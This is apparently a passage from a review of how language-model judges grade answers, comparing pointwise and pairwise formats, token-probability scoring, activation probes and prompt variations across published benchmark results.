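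| Judge | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Pairwise grading helped all four judges on ordinary answers, with GPT-4o gaining the most (17 points), but hurt all four on adversarial pairs, with GPT-3.5 losing the most (16 points). Both results fit Wang, Zhang and Choi's view that comparing answers takes a more capable judge, and neither fits the idea that weak judges gain the most from comparison. Wang, Zhang and Choi's view is also supported by their finding that judges with 7–8 billion parameters often did better with pointwise grading.

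GPT-3.5's 36% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the judge must have favored the misleading answers. Averaging over both orders can't fix this, because the judge's quality margin favors the worse answer on most pairs.

There is less evidence on small open judges. On the adversarial pairs, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained specifically for judging, fell from 48.9% pointwise to 39.2% pairwise. For Llama 3.1 8B, the fifth judge, Jeong and colleagues report two different pairwise accuracies on these pairs, 48.6% and 61.4%. The higher figure equals its pointwise accuracy, so it's unclear whether pairwise grading made this model less accurate.

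Differences in how the scores were extracted may explain part of the contrast between the benchmarks. The MT-Bench test, where a tie is a valid verdict, used the scores as the judge wrote them. The test on adversarial pairs used expected scores, which almost never tie. Unwanted ties could therefore have lowered pointwise accuracy on MT-Bench only. GPT-4o's pointwise accuracy there was lower than GPT-4o mini's, which would be odd if the test measured only ability. But the difference in score extraction can't explain why GPT-3.5's comparisons were so far below chance on the adversarial pairs.

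Jeong and colleagues suggest that a judge that sees two answers together pays too much attention to features that are easy to compare, such as length or tone. They read 100 of the judge's explanations that had led to wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it.

A more direct test used a method called PrePair, in which the judge first writes an analysis of each answer without seeing the other, then uses both analyses to choose. In the control condition, the judge wrote its analyses in the same format but with both answers in view. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 scored 37.6% in the control and 54.2% with separate analyses. GPT-4o mini rose from 68.7% to 78.1%, and GPT-4o scored 86.2% both ways. This is good evidence that the second answer itself distracts weaker judges. On MT-Bench, PrePair stayed within about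 3 points of ordinary pairwise grading, so it kept most of the benefit of comparison there.

The counterspeech results may reflect a similar problem. When comparing replies to the same message, the models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. OLMo 2 32B had an average kappa of 0.39 with the other models and 0.11 with the experts. The models may share preferences that the experts don't have, though Alali and colleagues didn't identify those preferences.

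### Near chance on one metric

Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, make a stronger claim for small pairwise judges. They study models that train on mathematical or medical problems whose answers they have already memorized. Such a model can invent reasoning to fit the memorized answer, and rewarding only correct answers encourages this. Lin and colleagues therefore add a judge that rewards sound reasoning.

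In their pairwise format, the judge compares a piece of reasoning with several others that the same model wrote after being given the correct answer. These "hinted" attempts tend to contain many flaws, which makes them a useful reference. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the score is the share of comparisons that the reasoning wins. Lin and colleagues tested three small judges, using a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to decide which reasoning was good:

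| Judge | Pointwise accuracy | Pairwise AUROC | Pairwise Precision@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.9 | 73.2 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.2 | 78.4 | 84.7 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that small pointwise judges can fall to near-random guessing while pairwise judgments remain stable, but the columns use different metrics. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good piece of reasoning scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 50. Precision@1 measures how often the judge's top choice, here out of eight, is good, so guessing gives the percentage of the reasoning that is good, which could be far above 50.

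Accuracy also depends on the cutoff between good and bad scores. Suppose half the reasoning is good, and a judge gives every good piece an 8 and every bad piece a 7. If any score above 5 counts as good, the judge's accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, but its AUROC is 100. The two judges near 53% could therefore have ranked the reasoning fairly well in the pointwise format too. Measuring AUROC in both formats would show how much comparison helped.

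The smallest judge, Qwen3 4B, is also an exception to the claim. Its pointwise accuracy was 78.2%, far above that of the two larger models. Parameter counts are a poor guide to capability here because the three models come from different families and generations.

Lin and colleagues also used these rewards to train Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives its average accuracy on two sets of benchmarks, one after training on mathematics and one after training on medicine:

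| Reward during training | Mathematics run | Medicine run |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| With a pointwise judge | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| With a pairwise judge, no hints | 53.4 | 49.9 |
| With a pairwise judge that sees a reference solution | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| With a pairwise judge and hinted attempts | 55.5 | 55.4 |

Training with the pointwise judge produced a worse model than training with no judge, but so did training with the pairwise judge without hints. Switching from pointwise to ordinary pairwise grading gained 0.6 points in the mathematics run and 2.1 in the medicine run. Comparing the reasoning with hinted attempts gained another 2.1 and 5.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from using hinted attempts as the comparison rather than from the switch to pairwise grading.

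Lin and colleagues attribute the pointwise reward's poor results to near-random guessing. But their own method used a 4-billion-parameter judge that assessed 78.2% of the reasoning correctly. If the pointwise reward came from the same model, guessing can't explain those results.

### Helping a pointwise judge with comparisons

Hinted attempts work partly because they give the judge a fixed reference. A pointwise judge can get some of the same help without comparing every pair. In *SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the judge first compares answers from several other models and turns the differences into weighted criteria. It then scores each new answer separately against those criteria, with one baseline answer in the prompt.

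This raised the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 51.8% to 65.4%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 59.6% to 74.5%. For a third judge, DeepSeek-R1, the study measured the parts separately:

| Pointwise method | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain score | 56.9% |
| Criteria written without comparing answers | 61.3% |
| Criteria from comparing one model's answers | 59.7% |
| Criteria from comparing several models' answers | 64.7% |
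| The same, plus a baseline answer | 69.6% |

Comparing answers helped only when they came from different models, probably because one model's answers are too alike to reveal many useful criteria. The baseline answer added another 5 points. These results suggest that much of the difficulty of scoring comes from having nothing to compare an answer with. They may not apply to small judges, since a weak model might write poor criteria.

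A developer can also provide the comparisons during training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that small models tend to draw the line between pass and fail inconsistently, citing earlier work including Tripathi and others (2025). Ordinary training data doesn't make the line clear, because a passing answer to one question and a failing answer to another differ in many unrelated ways.

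For each training item, Zangooei and colleagues had a larger model answer the same question with a second response that should get the opposite label. They tried to match the first response's style, length and topic. Another model checked the pair in both orders, and they kept the pair only if both verdicts matched the intended labels. They then trained Qwen3 8B on the single items and the pairs together, but tested it only pointwise, on six yes-or-no criteria such as whether a response contains a hallucination.

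They report macro-F1, an average over the two labels that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases:

| Version of Qwen3 8B | Macro-F1, pointwise test |
|---|---|
| No further training | 74.5 |
| Trained on pairs only | 75.9 |
| Trained on single items only | 87.9 |
| Average of the two trained models' parameters | 86.6 |
| Trained on both together | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone barely improved pointwise grading. A model can learn which of two responses is better without learning whether either should pass. Adding pairs to training on single items improved pointwise grading by 2.5 points. The gain was largest for hallucination, at 4.7 points. For leaks of unsafe content, it was within the normal variation between runs.

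No version was trained on the new responses as single items, so some of the 2.5 points might come from training on more responses. Training mattered more than size on these criteria. The best of three large commercial and open models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 78.6 without training on the task, 11.8 points below the 8-billion-parameter judge.

### The cost of comparing many answers

For a single pair of answers, the formats need the same number of calls. A pointwise judge scores each answer once, and a pairwise judge sees the pair once in each order, though its prompts are longer. The costs separate when there are more answers to rank. Scoring n answers takes n calls, while comparing all of them in both orders takes n(n − 1):

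| Answers | Scores | Comparisons in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 240 |
| 21 | 21 | 420 |

*SCAN* evaluates 21 models on 3,343 prompts. Pointwise grading takes about 70,000 scores, while pairwise grading would take 1.4 million comparisons, so Wang, Gu and colleagues rejected it. The difference also matters in training, where a pointwise score can serve directly as the reward for each new answer.

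Developers can make fewer calls by comparing only some of the pairs, as Liusie and colleagues suggest, but each answer's rank then depends on fewer comparisons. They can also compare every answer with a fixed set of references. With eight references and both orders, this takes 16 calls per answer, so the total grows in proportion to the number of answers. Eight answers need 128 calls, more than the 56 needed to compare them all with one another. Using fixed references takes fewer calls only when there are more than 17 answers. Lin and colleagues use eight hinted attempts as references, but they judge only reasoning that reached the correct answer, which lowers the number of calls.

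A developer considering a small pairwise judge should therefore compare it with a larger pointwise judge that has the same total cost. With 16 answers, comparing every pair in both orders takes 15 times as many calls as scoring each answer. If the cost of a call is proportional to the model's size, a pointwise judge 15 times as large would cost about the same, or up to 30 times as large if the pairwise prompts are twice as long. In the SummEval test, Flan-T5 3B roughly matched a pointwise judge about 100 times its size, so the small pairwise judge was still cheaper. With 101 answers, comparing every pair would take 100 times as many calls as scoring, and the small judge would no longer be cheaper.

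## Benchmark tests of token probabilities against written scores

Several tests of pairwise and pointwise grading also changed how the verdict was extracted, which mixed the two effects. Researchers can easily test extraction separately by running the judge once and recording both the verdict it writes and the token probabilities behind it. The probabilities usually match the reference labels better than the written verdict does, and in one test they nearly closed the gap between a small judge and a large one.

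### Early uses of the probabilities

Kadavath and others found in 2022 that large language models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. When such a model gave an option a probability of 70%, the option was right about 70% of the time. Calibration improved with model size, so small judges may be less well calibrated. But a judge doesn't need to be calibrated to rank answers correctly. Its probabilities can all be too high, as long as better answers get higher ones.

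Liu and others (2023) introduced G-Eval, the expected-score method that Liusie and colleagues tested. The model first wrote its own evaluation steps from a list of criteria. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so Liu and others asked it for a score 20 times and used the frequency of each score as an estimate of its probability. Later in 2023, Chiang and Lee found that the evaluation steps did not always help, and that the model's ratings agreed more closely with human ratings when it also explained them. G-Eval's good results therefore can't be credited to the probabilities alone.

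### What a yes or no leaves out

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, treat a written yes or no as a one-bit reduction of the judge's probabilities. They had three open models solve problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Each model then judged whether its own solutions were correct. They compared the written verdict with the probability of "yes" as a share of the total for "yes" and "no", using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and counts ties as half:

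| Judge | Benchmark | Written verdict | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 |

How the verdict is extracted changes which judge looks best. On GSM8K, Qwen is well behind Gemma and not far above chance when scored on written verdicts, but slightly ahead of Gemma when scored on token probabilities.

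Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities, depending on the model and benchmark, were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so much of the ranking must come from small differences at these extremes rather than from close calls. A written yes or no loses these differences. For example, a judge might give correct solutions a probability of 0.999 and wrong ones 0.98. It would write "yes" every time, for an AUROC of 0.5, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. Its only error is where it divides yes from no, as with the cutoff on pointwise scores.

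These judges assessed their own solutions to math problems with known answers, one solution at a time. A written choice between two summaries might lose less relative to token probabilities, because a general tendency to say yes can't affect it, though position bias can distort it similarly.

### Contradictions and judge size

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues tested whether using token probabilities reduces two kinds of inconsistency. In the first, a judge's scores conflict with its comparisons, for example when it scores response A higher than response B but prefers B when comparing them. In the second, the comparisons contradict one another. The judge might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or call A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C.

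For written comparisons, they asked in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Their alternative adds up the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both orders and picks the largest total. For scores, it uses a 100-point scale instead of a 5-point one and takes the expected score. Each cell below gives the result for written verdicts, then for probabilities:

| Judge | Scores conflict with comparisons | Contradictions within five answers | Pairwise accuracy |
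|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

With written verdicts, the 3B judge is 8.4 points less accurate than the 70B judge. With token probabilities, it is 2.7 points less accurate, and the 8B judge matches the 70B. If the required accuracy were 78%, the smallest Llama judge to meet it would be the 70B model with written verdicts and the 3B model with token probabilities.

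Some of this gain may come from fewer ties. When people preferred one answer, a tie counted as an error, and small judges tend to contradict themselves more often when the order of the answers changes. Coin flips would break about half of those ties correctly. If 14% of the 3B judge's pairs were such ties, coin flips alone would account for its gain of 6.9 points.

However, a judge that decided every pair at random would contradict itself in 88% of sets of five answers, compared with 17.8% for the 3B judge's probabilities. So the probabilities reflect a fairly stable preference, though not necessarily a good one, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself.

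A developer who can see only written scores, not token probabilities, can still get much of the gain in consistency by using a finer scale. Expected scores on the 5-point scale cut the 8B judge's conflicts from 29.7% to 26.1%, while switching to a 100-point scale cut them to 24.5%, and doing both cut them to 23.8%. The 70B judge's conflict rate was 17.1% with expected scores, 17.9% with the 100-point scale and 14.9% with both.

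DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training in reasoning, still had conflicts on 49.3% of pairs with expected scores, down from 58.8% with written scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

They also used the scores to train other models by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with those of a reference model:

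| Model trained | Scores used | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Written, 5-point | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Expected, 100-point | 24.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Written, 5-point | 15.1% | 16.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Expected, 100-point | 18.8% | 18.5% |

Llama's gain over the 5-point scores is 3.2 points, or 1.4 after adjusting for length. The finer scale may account for part of this gain, since the scale and the extraction method changed together. Wang and colleagues report the gain as 16.2 points, but that is Llama's gain over the model before DPO.

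### Keeping the distributions of several judges

Expected scores can be more useful than written ones even when a judge puts most of its probability on a single score. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini rate climate disclosures by 1,416 European companies from 1 to 5. The model nearly always put most of its probability on one score, but the expected scores still separated companies on an official list of climate leaders from the rest better than the written scores did.

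In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) compared expected scores with written scores for small open judges on summaries, dialogue, reasoning and translation. Expected scores had the higher rank correlation with human scores in most runs. This count excludes runs in which a judge gave every answer the same score, because rank correlation is undefined there. Written scores fail completely in those runs, so the count may understate the advantage of expected scores. Each of the five scales tested, from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

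*JudgeMoE* combined six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters by pooling their full probability distributions before computing a score. Suppose one judge gives a probability of 0.9 to a score of 4 and 0.05 each to 3 and 5, while another gives 0.2 to every score from 1 to 5. Averaging their expected scores of 4.0 and 3.0 gives 3.5. *JudgeMoE* instead multiplies the probabilities for each score, with a weight for each judge, and rescales the results. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are 0.16 for a 3, 0.68 for a 4 and 0.16 for a 5. The expected score is then 4.0, so the second judge no longer pulls it toward the middle of the scale. The drawback is that one judge can nearly rule out a score by giving it a probability near zero.

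A small network, trained on human scores, sets the weights for each answer. Liu and colleagues varied what this network could see of the judges' output:

| Information from each judge | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Written score | 0.263 |
| Expected score | 0.310 |
| Both scores | 0.367 |
| Summaries of the probabilities, such as confidence | 0.378 |

The written score is useful alongside the expected score because the difference between them carries information. For example, a judge that writes a 4 but has an expected score of 3.6 assigns some probability to lower scores. The change in the last step, from both scores to the summaries, was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

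On the ten main combinations of dataset and scale, the full method reached an average correlation of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for pooling with equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge in each case. The advantage over the best judge was not significant on these ten combinations, but it was significant across all sixteen tested. Judges often make the same mistakes (the correlation between their errors averaged 0.78), which limits how much pooling can help.

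Adding a weak judge can also make the pool worse. On one set of translations, the full method with all six judges reached a correlation of 0.038. Liu and colleagues then used separate validation data to pick the best two judges and retrained the network, which raised the correlation to 0.165, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge.

### Getting the probabilities

A developer who runs an open model can read every token's probability. Commercial vendors decide how much to reveal, and their choices differ between models and change over time. Chuang and colleagues could request token probabilities from OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, but G-Eval had no access to them for GPT-4. Gulati and Wunder note that commercial interfaces that return probabilities typically cover only the 20 most likely tokens.

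For a yes-or-no verdict, the probabilities of 20 tokens are enough. Gulati and Wunder imposed the same limit on their open models, and AUROC changed by less than 0.0001. Both verdict tokens were missing in at most 7 of 4,883 cases. A 100-point scale is harder, because the developer sees at most 20 of the possible scores. Some models also split a number such as 87 into two tokens, so the probability of the first token isn't the probability of the score.

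Finding the verdict tokens also takes some care. "Yes", "yes" and "YES" are different tokens, as are versions that start with a space, so a developer who reads only one of them misses part of the probability. A rule that is too broad picks up the wrong tokens. Gulati and Wunder found 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary that begin with "no", including "not" and "November", though exact matching changed their AUROC by at most 0.0011. The position of the verdict matters more. If the judge begins with "The better summary is", the first token's probabilities contain no verdict.

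Without access to the probabilities, the developer has to sample repeatedly. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested a majority vote over five sampled verdicts, using six judges on four benchmarks. The vote raised average accuracy only from 56.8% to 58.1%, while averaging over both orders raised it to 60.0%. A small gain is expected, because a majority vote mostly reproduces the verdict the judge was already most likely to give. To recover more of the information in the probabilities, the developer has to keep the split, such as four votes to one, and combine it with the split from the other order.

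The number of samples needed depends on how the judge's probability is spread across the possible answers. Four or eight samples were usually enough to rank the two summaries in the earlier example, where the judge spread its probability over three scores. That is far too few to distinguish a 0.98 probability of "yes" from a 0.999 probability. At 0.98, even 20 samples would all be "yes" 67% of the time, and distinguishing the two reliably would take more than 200 samples of each.

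### Training a classifier on a judge's activations

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The token probabilities come from the last layer. Mukherjee and Sitaram looked in earlier layers for information about which answer is better that the verdict does not reflect.

They tested 50 open judges on eight pairwise benchmarks. At every layer, they applied the model's own final output step to the activations, which shows how strongly that layer leans toward each verdict. They averaged these leanings over both orders and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from them. For a judge with 40 layers, the classifier has 41 adjustable numbers, and the judge itself doesn't change. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a separate classifier that knows only the lengths of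 the answers:

| Benchmark | Verdict, one order | Average of both orders | Classifier on activations | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 96% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 80% |
| RewardBench, easy | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 77% |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 62% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 59% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 52% |
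| PKU-SafeRLHF | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 51% |
| HH-RLHF | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 49% |

With the classifier, the weakest quarter of the judges rose from 50% to 65% on average, and their gap to the strongest quarter shrank from 17 points to 8. But the baseline for these figures is verdicts from a single order. Across all judges, the classifier gained 11.7 points on average, and averaging over both orders alone would give 4.8 of those points without human labels.

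The rest of the gain comes mostly from benchmarks where length predicts the human label. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, where length barely predicts the label, the classifier did slightly worse than the average of both orders. It gained the most on RewardBench 2 and LLMBar-Adversarial, but on both it was still less accurate than the classifier given only the lengths.

Mukherjee and Sitaram expected no benefit from using judges' activations in pointwise grading, where there is no second answer to differ in length or position, and they found none on two sets of responses in Indian languages. This only weakly supports their explanation, because the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with human scores on those sets (−0.006 and 0.013). The activations may not have contained useful information either.

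### Human labels and transfer

The classifier needs human labels, which AI feedback was supposed to replace. With 256 labels for each judge and benchmark, it raised average accuracy from 56.8% to 68.2% in the test with six judges. In a comparison with four judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram used the same 256 labels either to train the classifier or to fine-tune the judge with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The classifier raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, and LoRA raised it to 72.4%.

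The classifier did better in a test with 3,349 labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge, reaching 75.3%, compared with 70.0% for the judge's own verdicts and 65.9% after fine-tuning all the judge's parameters. Fine-tuning made the judge much worse on safety comparisons, though Mukherjee and Sitaram note that a better-tuned training recipe might have avoided this.

A classifier trained on one kind of data often fails on another. When a classifier trained on LLMBar-Adversarial was applied to RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 29 points. A classifier trained on several datasets together gained only 3 points on a dataset it had not seen. Classifiers transferred somewhat better to a new judge on the same benchmark. With no labels from the new judge, the classifier gained 8 points on LLMBar-Adversarial but lost 1 on JudgeBench and 3 on RewardBench 2.

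Gulati and Wunder found similar limits with mathematics. For each pair of model and benchmark, they trained a classifier on about 7,000 labeled solutions. The classifiers beat the token probabilities in five of six cases, with the largest gains for Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest judge. When they applied each classifier to the other benchmark, its AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.27, and the token probabilities did better in five of six cases. The models' numerical precision and the maximum solution length also differed between the benchmarks, so the change of problems may not explain the whole loss.

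### Preference labels from the classifier

Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested the labels in training. They labeled the same pairs with the judge's verdicts, with the classifier and with human preferences, and trained small models on each set by DPO. The table shows how often the trained model favored the answer people preferred on new pairs:

| Benchmark, size of trained model and judge | Judge's verdicts | Classifier | Human labels |
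|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Adversarial, 1.5B, 7B judge | 46.3% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial, 3B, 7B judge | 62.5% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B, 7B judge | 90.6% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| RewardBench 2, 1.5B, 9B judge | 94.0% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench 2, 3B, 7B judge | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.3% |

In the first row, the classifier's labels recovered about 90% of the difference between training on verdicts and training on human labels. That result comes from only 80 test pairs, and a second run of the setup in the last row showed no gain.

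The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem, because length alone predicts the human label 80% of the time on LLMBar-Adversarial and 96% on RewardBench 2. A model that had learned only which length to favor could therefore match most of the results in the table. The test shows that the classifier's labels passed on more of the benchmark's preferences than the verdicts did, but not that the trained models write better answers.

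### The judge's ability or the classifier's

A classifier with 41 parameters can't judge an answer by itself, so it must be using something the judge has computed. When Mukherjee and Sitaram shuffled the human labels before training, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. They also removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the activations. The small classifier then scored 61.0% on LLMBar-Adversarial, and a larger one that read the activations directly fell from 84.6% to 68.6%. The activations therefore still contain some information about which answer is better, although Mukherjee and Sitaram corrected only for the surface features they measured.

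It is less clear that this information amounts to an ability to judge. A model will represent many facts about two answers, including their length, tone and topic, even if it does not represent which is better. A classifier trained on human labels then learns which of those facts go with the preferred answer on that benchmark. The poor transfer between benchmarks fits this explanation. Mukherjee and Sitaram also removed the length bias from the judges' activations, and the verdicts agreed with people no more often than before. If length bias had been hiding a sound judgment, agreement should have risen.

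They showed that a classifier can predict the human label from the judge's activations and that editing those activations can change the verdict, but they do not claim that the judge used the information the classifier found. Gulati and Wunder suggest a fairer comparison, in which a classifier is given the same human labels but sees only the judge's output probabilities and simple features of the text. That would separate the value of the activations from the value of the labels.

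For a capability threshold, the important difference between these methods is whether they need human labels. Expected scores and averages over both orders use only the judge's outputs, so their accuracy measures the judge in that format. Accuracy with a classifier also depends on the classifier and several hundred human labels. If a 3B model reaches the threshold only with a classifier, a developer without human labels still can't use it as a judge.

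## Benchmark tests of few-shot examples, instruction length and repeated reasoning

Few-shot examples, longer instructions and requests for reasoning change what the judge reads, unlike a switch from written verdicts to token probabilities. Lee and colleagues measured the effect of these changes by varying the prompt while keeping the judge the same.

### Eleven prompts for one judge

The judge was PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three Google PaLM 2 models that Lee and colleagues tested. It compared 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of answers for each of three tasks. The short instructions only ask which answer is better. The detailed instructions resemble a guide for human raters, and for summaries they define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Lee and colleagues picked the few-shot examples by hand to cover a range of topics.

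| Instructions | Reasoning first | Examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | No | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short | No | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Short | Yes | 0 | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed | No | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | No | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| Detailed | No | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
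| Detailed | No | 8 | 69.8% | – | – |
| Detailed | Yes | 0 | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | Yes | 1 | 77.4% | 67.4% | 69.9% |
| Detailed | Yes | 2 | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

Many of these differences are small. With 3,500 pairs, an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, though comparisons between prompts are probably more precise because the judge saw the same pairs each time. The fall from 76.1% to 75.7% with two examples could be chance, but the fall from 77.4% to 69.8% with eight is too large to be chance. Lee and colleagues checked that every prompt fit within the judge's context window, so no text was cut off.

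They also checked whether they had picked bad examples. In ten trials on summaries, they put a different random example in the short prompt each time, and the best trial only matched the 76.1% reached with no example. A bad choice of example is therefore an unlikely explanation for the one-example result, but they did not repeat the check with eight examples, where the large loss occurred. They suggest that the judge already understood what makes a good summary or a helpful reply, so the examples were unhelpful or distracting. Unhelpful examples would explain why adding one or two made little difference, but a loss of 7.6 points requires some distraction.

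Prompted reasoning added 1.2 to 1.4 points under the short instructions, but only 0 to 0.6 under the detailed ones. For summaries, reasoning and detailed instructions may help in partly the same way, since both direct the judge to particular qualities. Either one alone added at least 1.3 points, and both together added 1.9. This overlap doesn't explain Lee and colleagues' result for helpfulness, where detailed instructions alone added nothing, yet most of the benefit of reasoning disappeared when they were used.

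### Why examples helped with harmlessness

Examples raised accuracy only on the harmlessness task, by 2.7 points under the short instructions. The prompt's wording may partly explain this. The two-example version asks the judge to choose the more *harmful* response but ends with "Preferred Response=". Its first example marks a response that explains how to embezzle money as "preferred" over one that deflects the question.

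Without examples, a judge given the same instruction and ending could easily take "preferred" to mean the better response. Examples would then help by showing what the verdict means, even if they taught the judge nothing about harm. The same clarification should also help a judge that reasons first, but two examples lowered its accuracy from 70.1% to 69.2%. Those examples contain written reasoning as well as a verdict, so they add more text and change how the judge explains its verdict.

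### Averaging over sampled rationales

In theory, averaging over several rationales recovers information that a single one leaves out. To test this, Lee and colleagues sampled 16 rationales for each order of the summaries. They varied the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to the probabilities it assigns them.

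| Rationales | Temperature | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Accuracy fell at every temperature. But the baseline differs from the other rows in two ways. It uses one rationale instead of 16, and that rationale is the most likely one instead of a random one. There is no result for a single rationale sampled at the same temperature. If one rationale at temperature 1.0 gave 69%, averaging would have added almost 4 points, and the whole loss would come from sampling. Lee and colleagues suspect something like this, because sampled rationales may be worse than the most likely one.

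The paper reports finding no common pattern in the rationales, but one of its examples comes from the kitten post. In the original data, only the longer summary names the parasite, giardia. At temperature 0, the judge preferred that summary for its accuracy and coverage. At temperature 1.0, it wrongly credited the shorter summary with naming giardia and chose that one instead.

Sampling 16 rationales in each order instead of four changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. If each rationale independently had a 70% chance of favoring the better summary, as in the earlier example, accuracy would have risen from 87% with eight rationales (four in each order) to 99% with 32. The errors therefore can't have been independent like this. On the pairs the judge got wrong, most of its rationales probably favored the worse summary, and more samples can't correct that.

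All four averages were below the 77.4% that the judge reached under the same detailed instructions without reasoning. Sampling sixteen rationales per order took much more compute than asking for the verdict directly and produced worse labels. The test covers only one large judge on one task, but a weaker judge's randomly sampled rationales are unlikely to be better.

### Examples and consistency between orders

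*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports how often three judges gave the same verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. This earlier test appears more favorable to examples, but it measures only the judges' consistency. For each of the benchmark's 80 questions, GPT-3.5 wrote two answers, which were often hard to tell apart. The few-shot prompt had three examples with verdicts from GPT-4: one in which the first answer was better, one in which the second was better, and a tie.

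| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored first position | Favored second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% → 63.7% | 75.0% → 21.2% | 0.0% → 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% → 55.0% | 50.0% → 16.2% | 1.2% → 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% → 77.5% | 30.0% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 12.5% |

All three judges became more consistent, though GPT-3.5's gain was only seven questions, and its position bias mostly shifted from the first answer to the second. Some of the improvement may come from ties, because a judge that calls two similar answers a tie in both orders counts as consistent, and one of the examples showed the judges how to call a tie.

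The researchers checked agreement with people only for GPT-4, and it was about the same with and without examples. The examples also made the prompts longer and each call four times as expensive, so the researchers left them out by default.

Claude v1 could also have made its large gain without learning anything about quality. Renaming the two assistants in the prompt, with no examples added, raised its consistency to 56.2%. Consistency also matters less to a developer who averages token probabilities over both answer orders.

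### Longer instructions

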